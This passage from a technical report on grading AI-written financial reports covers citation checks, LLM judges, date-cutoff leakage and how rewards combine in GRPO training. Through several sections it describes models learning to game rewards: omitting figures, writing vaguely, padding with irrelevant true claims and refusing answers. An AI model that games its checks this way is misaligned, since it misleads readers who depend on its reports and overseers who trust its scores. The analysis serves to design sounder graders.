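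They left four qualities for a judge to score: comprehensiveness, coherence, quality of assumptions and analytical depth. The last column below shows the average of these scores, on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Agent | Claims the citation supports | Claims it doesn't support | Claims the models couldn't check | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 86.0% | 11.2% | 2.9% | 2.02 |
| Perplexity | 75.6% | 18.5% | 5.9% | 2.12 |
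| Gemini | 69.6% | 17.3% | 13.1% | 2.31 |
| Grok | 53.2% | 34.1% | 12.7% | 2.02 |

Gemini's reports scored highest for quality, but their citations didn't support 17.3% of the claims. OpenAI's reports had the best citations and tied for the lowest quality score. The judge's definition of comprehensiveness includes citing sources consistently, which a report can do even if the sources don't support its claims.

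Haque and colleagues call the unsupported claims hallucinations. This category includes true claims with bad citations, such as the one about Amazon's share count, so the hallucination rate is not the percentage of claims that are false.

Claims that nobody can check have a large effect on the results. When Gemini followed a different report template, the share of supported claims fell from 69.6% to 45.0%, mainly because the share of uncheckable claims rose from 13.1% to 43.3%. Among the claims that the models could check, the supported share barely changed, from 80% to 79%. A grader that ignored uncheckable claims would therefore miss the decline and create an incentive to cite generic pages.

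The choice of judge mattered as well. Haque and colleagues tested three candidates by comparing their grades for pairs of reports with human grades.

| Reports graded | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's only | 75.0% | 45.0% | 30.0% |
| All four agents' | 80.0% | 53.8% | 31.2% |

They chose GPT-5. The test covered one report by each agent on each of eight companies, so the first row is based on eight reports and the second on 32. Eight experts graded the reports, with at least two for each report. GPT-5's lead over Gemini looks much smaller when measured by correlation with the human scores, which was 0.67 for GPT-5 and 0.61 for Gemini. Claude Sonnet 4's correlation was only 0.16, so it was a poor choice by either measure.

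### Applying a rubric to a long report

Judges are much more reliable when all the evidence is in the report itself. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark RuVerBench from existing rubrics in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* Its deep-research part has 1,615 items, each pairing a report with one criterion and a human label of met or unmet. The reports cover many fields and average about 7,100 tokens, or several thousand words.

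The best of the 18 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, about the same as the human annotators' average of 94.5%. On criteria about dates and numbers, it scored 93.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge in FrontierFinance, scored 95.2% on format but 85.0% on dates and numbers, so a judge with a good overall score can still be weak on dates and numbers, which matter in finance.

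RuVerBench also has 843 coding items, which use much longer records of an agent's work. The best judge on these items, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4%, compared with 90.5% for people. These results are less relevant to financial reports.

In the deep-research part, the judge sees only the question and the report, not the cited sources, so it can check whether a report gives Larkmoor's revenue and attaches a citation, but not whether the citation is right. Peng and colleagues also removed criteria that depended on missing outside information. The 94.7% therefore measures how well a judge finds required content in a report, and readers can't use a high score to answer any of the four questions about the cited documents.

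Some judges passed a report that met only part of a criterion, and others added requirements that the criterion didn't include. The errors of three leading judges on research reports overlapped by only 16.1% on average, which is a reason to combine judges from different developers. Asking the same judge several times brought only modest gains on these reports, mostly within the first three to five votes.

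### Citing a document from the future

A citation can pass all four questions and still be invalid if the document came out after the report's cutoff date. Suppose Larkmoor published its 2025 earnings release on 5 February 2026 and filed its 10-K on 20 February. A report with a cutoff date of 10 February can use the release but not the 10-K. Benchmarks need cutoffs to test forecasts on past events, because an agent that can read the 10-K could copy the result it should be predicting.

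The date that matters is the one on which the information became public. *BuySideFlow* (2026), a benchmark of investment research, distinguishes this date from the end of the reporting period, the date a change takes effect and the date a database stored the record. In one of its examples, a fund manager's appointment took effect on 23 December but became public on 25 December. Larkmoor's financial year ended on 31 December, but its revenue for the year would not have been public in time for a report dated 2 January.

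Cutoffs also apply to the grader's own data. If the 2025 10-K restated 2024 revenue from $1,000m to $980m, the expected value for a report dated 10 February would still be $1,000m, unless the earnings release had already given the new figure. A grader that used today's data would penalize the report for omitting a revision published after the report's date.

The simplest way to enforce a cutoff is to put it in the prompt. Haque and colleagues did this and found that nearly all the citations in 100 AI reports complied. But the dates of the citations don't show what else the agent read. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* that date filters on search engines are unreliable too. For 71% of questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page revealed major information from after the cutoff. Forecasts that used the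 leaky pages had a Brier score, a measure of error in probability forecasts, of 0.10, compared with 0.24 without leaks and 0.25 for always answering 50%.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) lists ordinary causes of such leaks: pages that publishers update without changing the date, sidebars with current news, and search engines that have no record of when a page first appeared.

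Xiao, Han and colleagues (2026) avoid the live web in *FinanceHarness*. They collected more than 100 million articles, extracted each one's publication date and built a server to search them. Every question in their benchmark, FinanceGym, has a cutoff date, and the server returns only articles published on or before it. If they detect a leak, they void the whole run instead of deducting points.

The system compiles its numbered citations from pages the agent has visited, so the sources should exist and meet the cutoff. If a draft has no citations, the system can add them afterwards. It then prompts the model to soften or attribute any claim that the model can't connect to something it has read. These steps don't guarantee that a cited page supports the claim, because the model that wrote the sentence also judges whether they are connected.

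The date limit also has gaps. If a publisher revised an article after its stated date but before Xiao and colleagues collected it, the server could still return the later text. A cutoff by day is too coarse for an earnings release that comes out after the market closes. *Investor's Last Exam* (2026) is stricter. It tracks when each version of a document became available and releases only versions from before the cutoff. If a record has a date but no time, agents can't see it until that day is over. The same rules apply to searches, downloads and cached results.

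Search filters can't remove what a model learned in training. FinanceGym has separate criteria for facts available before the cutoff and for outcomes after it, and no system in the main comparison scored above 12.8% on the outcomes. The models evidently didn't remember many of the outcomes, but they could still have remembered some.

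## Why checking only stated figures rewards vague reports

Checks on figures, calculations and citations can only test what a report states. If a report leaves out Larkmoor's operating margin, code has no margin to recompute and no citation to open. A grader that looks only for errors in stated figures will therefore tend to find fewer errors in reports that state fewer figures.

### How the odds favor a short report

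Suppose a model gets each figure right with probability 0.95, independently of the others, and a report passes only if all its figures are right. The chance of passing depends on how many figures the report contains:

- 20 figures: 0.95²⁰ = 36%
- 5 figures: 0.95⁵ = 77%
- No figures: 100%

"Revenue rose strongly" contains no figure, so it can't fail at all.

If half the reports in a large GRPO group have 20 figures and half have five, these odds give an average reward of about 0.57. The shorter reports score about 0.21 above that on average, and the longer ones about 0.21 below. Training would then make short reports more likely, although the model would be no better at getting a figure right.

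Scoring a report by the share of its figures that are right, instead of requiring all of them to be, weakens the incentive to leave figures out but doesn't remove it, because some figures are harder to get right than others. If the model is right 99% of the time on five headline figures and 90% of the time on fifteen that need a calculation, a report with only the headline figures scores 99% on average and the full report scores 92%.

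The incentive also weakens as models improve. At 99% accuracy per figure, the report with 20 figures passes 82% of the time and the one with five passes 95% of the time. But a checker's false alarms have the same effect as a model's errors. If it wrongly rejects 5% of correct figures, a perfect report with 20 figures passes only 36% of the time. VeriFin wrongly rejected about 6% of GPT-5.5's right answers, so even a very accurate model could learn to give fewer figures.

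### Omission, vagueness, hedging and caution

A report can avoid a checkable figure in several ways, and one kind of uncertain wording is good practice.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Omission | The report never mentions Larkmoor's operating margin |
| Vague wording | "Revenue rose strongly" |
| Hedging | "Revenue may have been somewhere around $1.2bn" |
| Warranted caution | "The shares are worth $20.00 if cash flow grows by 3% a year, but $16.57 at 2% and $24.80 at 4%" |

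The 10-K gives Larkmoor's revenue and the inputs for its margin, so a report has no reason to be vague about either. Caution is warranted about the terminal growth rate, though, because it is an estimate. Giving a range of values shows the reader that the valuation is uncertain, and it can make the report easier to check by adding two figures that code can recompute.

Omitting a figure is sometimes reasonable. A one-page summary doesn't need 40 figures, and a model that can't find a figure should leave it out or say that it couldn't find it. Code can't distinguish a sensible omission from an evasive one unless someone has specified what the report should contain.

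Hedged language caused false alarms in FinGround. A developer could remove them by skipping every hedged claim, but then a model could keep any number from being checked by putting "approximately" in front of it.

### Two models and five rewards

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, tested what models learn when the reward depends on whether their claims have support. The study isn't about finance. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on 4,000 prompts. Half came with a document, and half were open prompts from chatbot users. For each model, they used the same prompts and GRPO training recipe and changed only the reward.

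A judge labeled each factual sentence as supported or not, and marked each point on a rubric as covered or missing. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash had each written a rubric for every prompt, and a third model merged the two. The rewards use three scores:

- Grounding (G) is 1 if the response has no unsupported or contradictory sentence, and 0 otherwise.
- Coverage (C) is 0.8 times the share of required points that the response covers. Optional points can add up to 0.2, but only after the response has covered every required point.
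- Preference (P) is 1 if a judge prefers the response to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise.

One of the rewards also counts F, the number of supported sentences. The results below are averages over four sets of test questions.

| Reward | Qwen grounding | Qwen coverage | DeepSeek grounding | DeepSeek coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.214 | 0.459 | 0.206 | 0.364 |
| G | 0.412 | 0.334 | 0.512 | 0.163 |
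| G + 0.1 × log(1 + F) + 0.1P | 0.308 | 0.418 | 0.496 | 0.223 |
| 0.5G + 0.5C | 0.258 | 0.480 | 0.499 | 0.457 |
| 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1P | 0.273 | 0.499 | 0.382 | 0.461 |
| C | 0.097 | 0.546 | 0.149 | 0.528 |

The grounding-only reward nearly doubled the share of Qwen's responses that were fully grounded, but Qwen's responses covered less of what the prompts called for and shrank from 16.0 factual sentences to 11.7. DeepSeek's responses changed in the same direction, but by more. The paper's appendix swaps DeepSeek's results for the first two rewards, so the 0.163 and the 0.223 may be reversed. Coverage fell steeply in both cases.

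Rewarding any supported sentence didn't restore Qwen's coverage to its original level, although its responses grew to 19.9 factual sentences. The two rewards that combined grounding with coverage improved both grounding and coverage in both models. With the coverage-only reward, Qwen wrote 36.0 factual sentences per response, but fewer than one response in ten was fully grounded.

The experiment probably understates how far a grounding-only reward can push a model toward evasive answers. In early runs, DeepSeek's responses shortened sharply within a few training steps, so Wang and colleagues added a penalty for answers too short to judge. The published results therefore include some protection against the crudest evasion.

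However, about 70% of the fall in Qwen's average coverage comes from a single test set, in which the model writes biographies from memory. Coverage collapsed there under every reward, including the coverage-only reward, so the grounding-only reward can't fully explain the fall.

The trade-off also appears on FACTS Grounding, another of the four test sets, which is much closer than the biographies to writing from a 10-K because it supplies the source document. Averaged over the two judges, the grounding-only reward raised Qwen's grounding there from 0.44 to 0.81 but cut its coverage from 0.60 to 0.43. The number of factual sentences fell from 9.5 to 4.6.

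But training can improve both grounding and coverage. On the same test set, DeepSeek trained with equal weights on the two reached 0.78 for grounding and 0.73 for coverage, up from 0.37 and 0.62. It scored higher on both measures than it did with either reward that lacked a coverage term. Qwen did face a trade-off, scoring 0.61 for grounding and 0.72 for coverage with the equal-weight reward.

Some of the apparent loss of grounding comes from longer responses. On FACTS Grounding, Qwen trained only for coverage wrote about 28 factual sentences per response, and 25% of its responses had no unsupported sentence. If each sentence has the same independent chance of being supported, this implies that about 95% of sentences were supported. The same calculation gives about 96% for the grounding-only model and 92% for the untrained one. The estimate is rough because errors tend to cluster, but it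 agrees with the training curves, where support for individual claims changed much less than grounding or coverage. A test that fails a response for one unsupported sentence can therefore make a long, careful report look much less reliable than a short one.

The models also became more cautious on other tasks. On CL-bench, which grades answers against checklists, Qwen's score fell from 0.126 to 0.090 after grounding-only training. A model that learns to avoid risky claims in earnings summaries might also leave more out of a valuation memo.

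### The gated reward without results

In their introduction, Wang and colleagues write that a reward that multiplies coverage by grounding has the same weakness outside the training tasks as a reward for grounding alone. This gated reward would give no credit for coverage if even one sentence lacked support. The claim is plausible, but the paper contains no results for a gated reward. The main and appendix tables cover the same five rewards, none of them gated, and the section that defines the rewards gives no formula for one.

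The paper also describes its reported coverage as "gated by grounding", but a strict gate can't have produced these numbers. Under the coverage-only reward, only 9.7% of Qwen's responses were fully grounded, so a strict gate would have limited average coverage to at most 0.097, but the table gives 0.546. The study therefore supports adding a coverage term but doesn't measure how a gate compares with a sum.

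### Padding with true claims

A model can also raise its score by adding safe but unnecessary claims. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found both problems while training a model to write factual answers. When they rewarded only the share of correct claims, the answers became shorter and less detailed. When they considered detail as well, a model could inflate the reward with facts unrelated to the question.

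In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work weren't readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. A report on Larkmoor could likewise say little about Larkmoor itself and give many correct facts about the history of the pump industry.

Their final reward has three parts:

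reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × P

Here F is the number of correct claims, T is the total number of claims, and P is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model. The weights λ and μ control how much detail and preference count. The program VeriScore splits the answer into claims and checks each against web search results. On six benchmarks, training raised the model's precision, or share of correct claims, by an average of 23.1 percentage points, and its answers contained 23% more correct claims. A judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's more than half the time.

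Rewarding detail evidently doesn't have to reduce accuracy, but the formula can still reward padding. Suppose both weights are 0.1, the values Wang and colleagues used in their version. A report with six correct and relevant claims scores 6 ÷ 7 + 0.1 × log 7 = 1.05, plus 0.1 if the judge prefers it. With ten true but irrelevant claims added, it scores 16 ÷ 17 + 0.1 × log 17 = 1.22. The padded report scores higher even if the judge prefers the shorter one.

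In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five training methods, including this one, and looked for such padding. They found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies written by their version of Chen and colleagues' model. The reward rose with the number of these claims, and its relevance term contributed too little to offset the increase.

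That shows what the reward favors, but not that training taught the model to pad. Other models that wrote long answers padded at similar rates. A relevance filter removed an average of 1.4 supported claims from each of the untrained model's biographies and 1.1 from each of the trained model's, so padding didn't increase in this run. Amatya and colleagues also used only a tenth of the published number of training steps. In their original test, precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9% and the number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. With a longer run, the model might have exploited the reward more, or reproduced more of the published gains.

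FAITH, another of the five methods, shows that precision can be misleading without a measure of content. Its training uses short reference answers, and the resulting model made 0.6 claims per biography on average, compared with 27.6 for the untrained model. It still had the highest precision of all the models, at 37.4%, so a grader using precision alone would have ranked its biographies first.

### Making missing figures count

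A direct remedy is to list the required figures before grading, then divide the number of correct figures in the report by the number on the list. Suppose a report on Larkmoor should contain 20 figures. A report that gives only five, all correct, now scores 5 ÷ 20, or 25%. One that gives all 20 and gets 19 right scores 95%.

This creates an incentive to guess. If a wrong figure and a missing figure both score zero, a model should always print a number, however unsure it is. A wrong figure therefore has to cost more than a missing one. If a correct figure earns 1 point, a missing one 0 and a wrong one −c, stating a figure pays on average when

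p > c ÷ (1 + c)

where p is the probability that the figure is right. A penalty of 1 makes it worthwhile to state anything more likely right than wrong. A penalty of 4 raises the threshold to 80%.

KnowRL, another method in Amatya and colleagues' study, sets such a threshold for short questions. It gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected score than declining only if the chance of being right is above two-thirds. When they trained with the published learning rate, or without a preparatory training stage, the model ended up refusing to answer. Even with a sensible threshold, a model can learn to avoid answering if it starts out wrong too often or the training is unstable.

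Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, apply a similar rule to each claim in a long answer. The rule gives 1 point for a correct claim and deducts 0.6 for every claim, right or wrong. A claim raises the score on average if it is more than 60% likely to be right. At 95% accuracy, each of Larkmoor's figures adds an average of 0.35 points, so 20 figures add 7.0 points and five add 1.75. When Liu and Wang raised the deduction to 1.0, even a correct claim added nothing, and the model became too conservative.

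Correct claims should earn points only if they are relevant, since any true claim would otherwise count. A fixed list of required figures avoids that problem, but it gives no credit for an important figure that the list's author overlooked. It can also penalize a sound report for omitting a figure that doesn't apply, such as inventory for a company that sells only services.

A grader also needs a rule for reports with nothing to check, because the share of correct claims is undefined when a report makes no claims. On a set of general questions, FAITH's precision was 10% when Amatya and colleagues counted answers without claims as zero, but 78% when they left those answers out. Skipping reports with no checkable claims would therefore hide the vagueness that the grader needs to penalize.

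### Paying for content

A coverage term handles required content that isn't numerical, such as an explanation of the main risks. It can also be enough to reverse the preference for short reports. Take the reward 0.5G + 0.5C, with 20 required figures, no optional points and credit only for correct figures. At 95% accuracy per figure, the two reports on Larkmoor earn on average:

- 20 figures: 0.5 × 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.56
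- 5 figures: 0.5 × 0.77 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.48

With grounding alone, the averages would be 0.36 and 0.77, so the coverage term changes which report wins.

How well a coverage term works depends on how the criteria are worded. "Revenue rose strongly" meets the criterion "discusses revenue growth" but not "states that revenue grew 20%". If vague sentences can meet most of the rubric, the coverage term will reward a report that mentions every topic and gives no figures. Someone also has to list in advance what matters, and a model may then write to that list and ignore an unusual item in the filing.

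Wang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both use a relevance term, which discourages padding but compares whole answers. The better answer therefore earns one point whether it contains one more useful figure or ten. Wang and colleagues also tell the judge not to focus on factuality. This avoids counting accuracy twice, but a fluent report with no figures could then win the comparison.

Checking the relevance of each claim is more precise but also unreliable. In Amatya and colleagues' audit, the model that filtered claims was correct for 99% of those it kept but only 55% of those it removed. A reward that used this filter would often deny credit for relevant facts, which in a financial report might be details of a lease or pension that matter to only some readers.

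### Penalizing hedged language

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a penalty aimed at hedging. The study trains a model to describe images, where "a red or orange car" is a safe way to avoid naming the color. After calculating the main reward, a program counts hedging phrases and applies this formula:

new reward = reward × e^(−0.1 × excess hedges)

The description can contain one hedge for every 90 words without penalty. One hedge beyond that limit reduces the reward by about 10%, and five reduce it by 39%. Phrases that count as hedges include "possibly", "might be", "approximately" and "hard to tell".

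The penalty reduced the model's hedging phrases from 1.75 to 0.89 per 100 words. On 160 test images, false statements fell from 1.60 to 1.52 per image and missing facts rose from 0.76 to 0.80. These last two changes are too small to show whether the descriptions became more useful.

The same list would work badly for financial reports. It would count "approximately $1.2bn", a reasonable way to round Larkmoor's revenue, and "may" in "Customers may delay orders", a normal description of a risk. But nothing on the list matches "Revenue rose strongly", so the vaguest sentence would escape the penalty. The number of hedges allowed without penalty also grows with length, so adding 90 words of padding would allow one more.

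A better rule would depend on what the report is hedging about. *ClaimDiff-RL* partly does this in its main reward, where the judge treats a hedge as an error only if the image clearly shows the answer. A financial grader could do the same with filings, rejecting "may have been around $1.2bn" for reported revenue but accepting a range for future growth. The judge would then have to separate reported facts from estimates, which it can get wrong.

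The study also gives a neutral reward when the judge finds no differences between a description and a reference description. Giving full marks in that case would reward short, noncommittal descriptions. A code checker could likewise give a neutral score to a report with no checkable figures.

Confidence levels are another way to allow warranted caution. Liu and Wang train a model to attach a probability to each claim, so a grader can test whether claims with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. They had to train confidence separately from accuracy because combining the two in a single reward pushed about 95% of the stated probabilities above 0.9, whether or not the claims were right. Even the separately trained model's confidence is too weak a signal to decide which figures to excuse, since on one benchmark it ranked a correct claim above a wrong one only about 67% of the time,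 where chance would give 50%.

### What a test in finance would need

None of these experiments used a hybrid grader, which combines code checks with a judge's rubric score, to train a model to write financial reports. The closest is a training run by Xiao and colleagues, who used GRPO on 172 financial research tasks. Their reward weighted a rubric score at 0.6 and a judge's view of the report and the research behind it at 0.4. The average score on FinanceGym rose from 32.4% to 32.8%, a gain smaller than the benchmark's standard error of 0.8 points. Xiao and colleagues don't describe any code that checks figures, and they didn't measure whether the reports became vaguer.

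Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, use a hybrid reward. They work at the investment company Vanguard, but they trained their model to rewrite search queries, using general-knowledge questions. As part of the reward, code counts how many of the names, numbers and dates in the original question remain in the rewritten query, and reduces the reward if too many are missing. A similar count could detect a report that replaces the figures in its source with adjectives.

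A direct test would start with one model and a fixed set of filings, and train separate copies with different rewards:

- A judge's rubric score alone
- The rubric score plus the share of stated figures that are correct
- The rubric score plus the share of required figures that are correct, with a penalty for wrong ones
- The same reward as the third, plus a penalty for hedging about facts in the filings

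The researchers would need to train every copy with the same recipe, several times each, because a single run can drift by chance. They would then compare the models' reports on companies not seen in training. For each report, they would count the required figures, the irrelevant figures, and the sentences that describe a change without giving its size, and calculate the share of stated figures that are right. Analysts who didn't know which reward produced each report would judge how useful it was and whether its caution was warranted.

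If checking only stated figures encourages evasion, reports should include fewer of the required figures under the second reward, and the figures they do state should be more accurate. But this could also happen if the model dropped only figures it would have got wrong. To find out whether it also dropped figures it could have given correctly, the researchers could ask the trained model for each missing one. If a report left out Larkmoor's operating margin but the model correctly answered 15% when asked, training would have removed a correct figure, whereas an answer of 16% would mean the omission had kept an error out of the report.

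## Gates, sums and grouped criteria

A hybrid grader gives each report two scores, but GRPO requires a single reward. The first score, v, is the share of figures that pass the programmatic checks, and the second, q, is the judge's rubric score. Both range from 0 to 1. The rule that combines them determines how much reward a well-written report can get when its numbers are wrong.

### Four formulas and two reports

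There are four main ways to combine the scores:

- Weighted sum: reward = a × v + (1 − a) × q, where a is the weight on the checks.
- Product: reward = v × q.
- Hard gate: reward = q if v = 1, and 0 otherwise.
- Grouped criteria: reward = (W₁g₁ + W₂g₂ + … + Wₖgₖ) ÷ (W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₖ), where W is a group's weight and g is 1 if every criterion in the group holds and 0 if any of them fails.

If the reward is a sum, raising the prose score q by 0.1 adds the same amount whether the figures are right or wrong. If it is a product, the same increase adds 0.1 × v, where v is the score for the figures, so a report whose figures all fail gains nothing from better prose. With a hard gate, better prose raises the reward only if every figure has passed. Grouped criteria work like a gate within each group and like a sum across groups.

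Suppose a detailed report on Larkmoor gives eight figures, seven of them right, and the judge scores it 0.9. A vague report gives only one figure, which is right, and the judge scores it 0.7. For the last row of the table, the eight figures are split into two groups, four about performance and four about the valuation. Each group carries a quarter of the weight, and q carries the other half. A group passes if none of its figures is wrong. When all eight figures are required, none can be missing either.

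| Rule | Detailed, stated figures only | Vague, stated figures only | Detailed, all 8 required | Vague, all 8 required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sum | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| Product | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Hard gate | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Two groups of figures | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.35 |

When the checks cover only stated figures, the detailed report narrowly outscores the vague one under the sum and the product, while the vague report ranks higher under the gate and the groups. A second wrong figure would lower the detailed report's score to 0.83 under the sum and 0.68 under the product, and the vague report would then rank higher under all four rules.

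Requiring all eight figures matters more here than the choice of formula. With that requirement, the vague report's check score drops from 1 to 1/8, and that report clearly loses to the detailed one under three of the rules. The hard gate gives both reports 0, so it no longer favors vagueness, but it treats one wrong figure and seven missing ones as equally bad. If the gate required only seven of the eight figures to be correct, the detailed report would score 0.9 and the vague one 0.

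### What a wrong valuation costs in a sum

The argument for strictness is that when criteria scores are summed, points from easy criteria can make up for a wrong valuation. The $28 report on Larkmoor scored 0.77 this way, even though the judge caught the error.

Real benchmarks have the same problem. MBABench-2.0 calculates a weighted score as well as a pass rate. An agent with wrong final calculations loses about 10% of the total weighted score when all the criteria apply, because many other criteria cover structure and formatting. Poeltl and colleagues say that an agent that returned the input workbook unchanged would generally score around 50%, and they warn that the score can look deceptively high for an unusable spreadsheet.

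Training makes this worse, because a policy improves fastest where points are easiest to gain. In the Larkmoor rubric, the valuation has a weight of 1.0 and the discussion of risks 0.7. Suppose a policy succeeds at each half the time. If it learned to mention the risks every time, it would gain an average of 0.35 points before the division by total weight. Raising its success rate on the valuation from 50% to 55% could be much harder and would gain 0.05 points.

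When an evaluation makes BankerToolBench's critical criteria a condition for passing, points for tidy slides can't make up for failing one of them.

### A medical experiment on compensation

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested what a policy learns when criteria can compensate for one another. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on clinical rather than financial questions, and an AI judge marked each answer against a rubric. They then measured coverage and appropriateness, each on a scale of 0 to 100. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria for each case, like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians wrote and that training never used, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

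With a weighted sum, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The model's answers became about four times as long. Its answer to "My baby has a fever" ran to nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text. Two judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, in 66% and 94% of the pairs where they had a consistent preference.

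The researchers then changed one thing at a time. In some runs, they grouped the criteria without changing the wording, and the judge passed a group if all its criteria held. Their method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a short paragraph with a failure clause, which names a condition that fails the whole group, such as delaying urgent care.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
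| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum, with triple weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit in each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

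Shorter answers barely helped, so length alone doesn't explain the fall. Extra weight on the critical criteria didn't help either, so giving a valuation more points may not be enough alone to protect it. A penalty for drifting from the original model restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop most of the learning. The dataset wasn't the cause either, since ordinary supervised training on its sample answers raised appropriateness to 66.3.

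Grouping makes the reward for meeting one criterion depend on the others. Suppose Larkmoor's valuation group has four figures, and the policy gets each of the first three right 90% of the time, independently. Getting the fourth right then earns the group's weight 73% of the time, or never if one of the first three is always wrong.

Partial credit within groups and one overall score for the whole list both did about as well as strict groups, so the results don't show that strict groups are the best choice. The result for the overall score fits the finding by Gunjal and colleagues that a single rating gave the strongest results. In all of these rewards, no criterion earns points on its own, but none of them brought appropriateness back to its original level. ProRubric still adds up the groups, so extra material can still raise the score, and its answers were about three times as long as the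 untrained model's.

How far this carries over to financial reports depends on the criteria. Answers could easily meet many of the medical criteria by naming a checklist item without analyzing it. When the researchers edited answers before any training, adding such a mention raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A financial report can't meet a criterion such as "states 2025 revenue as $1,200m" just by mentioning revenue.

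The study's science rubrics are closer to that kind of criterion, because many require a derivation. For science, the sum reduced appropriateness by 11.2 points, compared with 28.9 in a matching test for medicine. But grouping the science criteria without rewording them recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. Easy points may therefore make up for failures less when criteria concern figures than when they resemble "discusses the main risks", and grouping may also help less.

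### When every report fails

A strict gate can waste samples in GRPO, which learns only from differences in reward within a group of sampled reports. If each report passes a hard gate with probability p and the samples are independent, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Bansal and colleagues calculate that with a success rate of 10% and eight samples, this chance is 0.9⁸, or 43%. Those groups would provide no training signal. Sampling 16 reports would cut the share to 19% but double the computation needed to generate them.

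Success rates quickly fall this low when a gate requires many figures. The table's assumptions are 20 required figures, independent errors and eight reports in each group.

| Accuracy per figure | Chance that a report passes | Chance that all eight fail |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 3% |
| 90% | 12% | 35% |
| 80% | 1% | 91% |

A hard gate therefore gives the least guidance to the models that make the most mistakes, while a sum would still rank a report with 18 correct figures above one with 15.

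When every report in a group passes, a pass-or-fail reward gives no signal, but a gated rubric score does, because the reports still differ in q.

Both kinds of uniform group appeared in Bansal and colleagues' query-rewriting study at Vanguard, which used the small model Qwen3-1.7B. The baseline reward was 1 if the search found the answer and 0 otherwise. Rewards differed within only 6.5% of groups. The study also reports that every rewrite scored zero in 18.3% of groups. If both figures describe the same groups, all eight rewrites succeeded in about three quarters of them, so the baseline's lack of signal came mostly from easy questions. A gate followed by a good rubric would have given the model something to learn from those questions.

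### Floored gates and a blend

The Vanguard reward is a compromise between a gate and a sum:

reward = a × (retrieval score × faithfulness × form) + (1 − a) × rubric score

The retrieval score depends on how many of the top results contain the answer and how high they rank. Code calculates two multipliers, one for keeping the content of the original question and one for being a clean, single-line query. Their floors are 0.4 and 0.5, so even the worst rewrite keeps 20% of its retrieval score. The rubric score is added afterward. The weight a was 0.85, 0.70 or 0.55.

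With a floor of 0.4, the formula q × (0.4 + 0.6v) would give the detailed Larkmoor report 0.83. It would give the vague one 0.33 if all eight figures were required. A report with every figure wrong would keep 40% of its rubric score, which may be too generous for a document that someone will use to buy shares.

| Reward | Answer in the top three results | Groups with a difference in reward |
|---|---|---|
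| No rewriting | 71.9% | – |
| Pass or fail | 68.0% | 6.5% |
| Retrieval score with floored multipliers | 71.9% | 41.4% |
| The same, blended with the rubric | 73.6% to 74.0% | 43.9% to 44.6% |

Training on the pass-or-fail reward led to worse searches than using the unedited questions. The floored version gave differing rewards within far more groups, but its searches only matched those from the unedited questions. Only the rubric, based on experts' explanations of about 100 examples, led to better searches. A reward can evidently vary a lot within a group without guiding the policy toward better searches.

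Bansal and colleagues found that the weight on the rubric made little difference across the range they tried. But they trained on general-knowledge questions, not report writing. They also didn't compare their floored multipliers with ones that drop to zero, so their results support blending more than they support any particular floor. *From Refuse to Richness* also found that soft combinations could raise grounding and coverage together.

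### An allowance for the judge's mistakes

MBABench-2.0 passes a workbook only if its final calculations pass a coded check. The workbook may still fail a few of the other criteria, with a separate limit for each of four levels of importance.

Poeltl and colleagues set the limits partly so that a perfect workbook would usually pass despite false alarms by the judge. They assume that the judge wrongly flags each satisfied criterion 1.82% of the time, the rate from their test on agents' workbooks, and that its mistakes are independent. At the top level, the judge grades 11 criteria and the rule allows one violation:

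- No false alarms: 0.9818¹¹ = 81.7%
- Exactly one: 11 × 0.0182 × 0.9818¹⁰ = 16.7%
- Within the limit: 81.7% + 16.7% = 98.4%

The other levels work in the same way.

| Importance | Criteria the judge grades | Violations allowed | Chance that a perfect workbook stays within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra important | 11 | 1 | 98.4% |
| Highly important | 35 | 2 | 97.4% |
| Important | 46 | 3 | 99.0% |
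| Not absolutely crucial | 17 | 2 | 99.7% |

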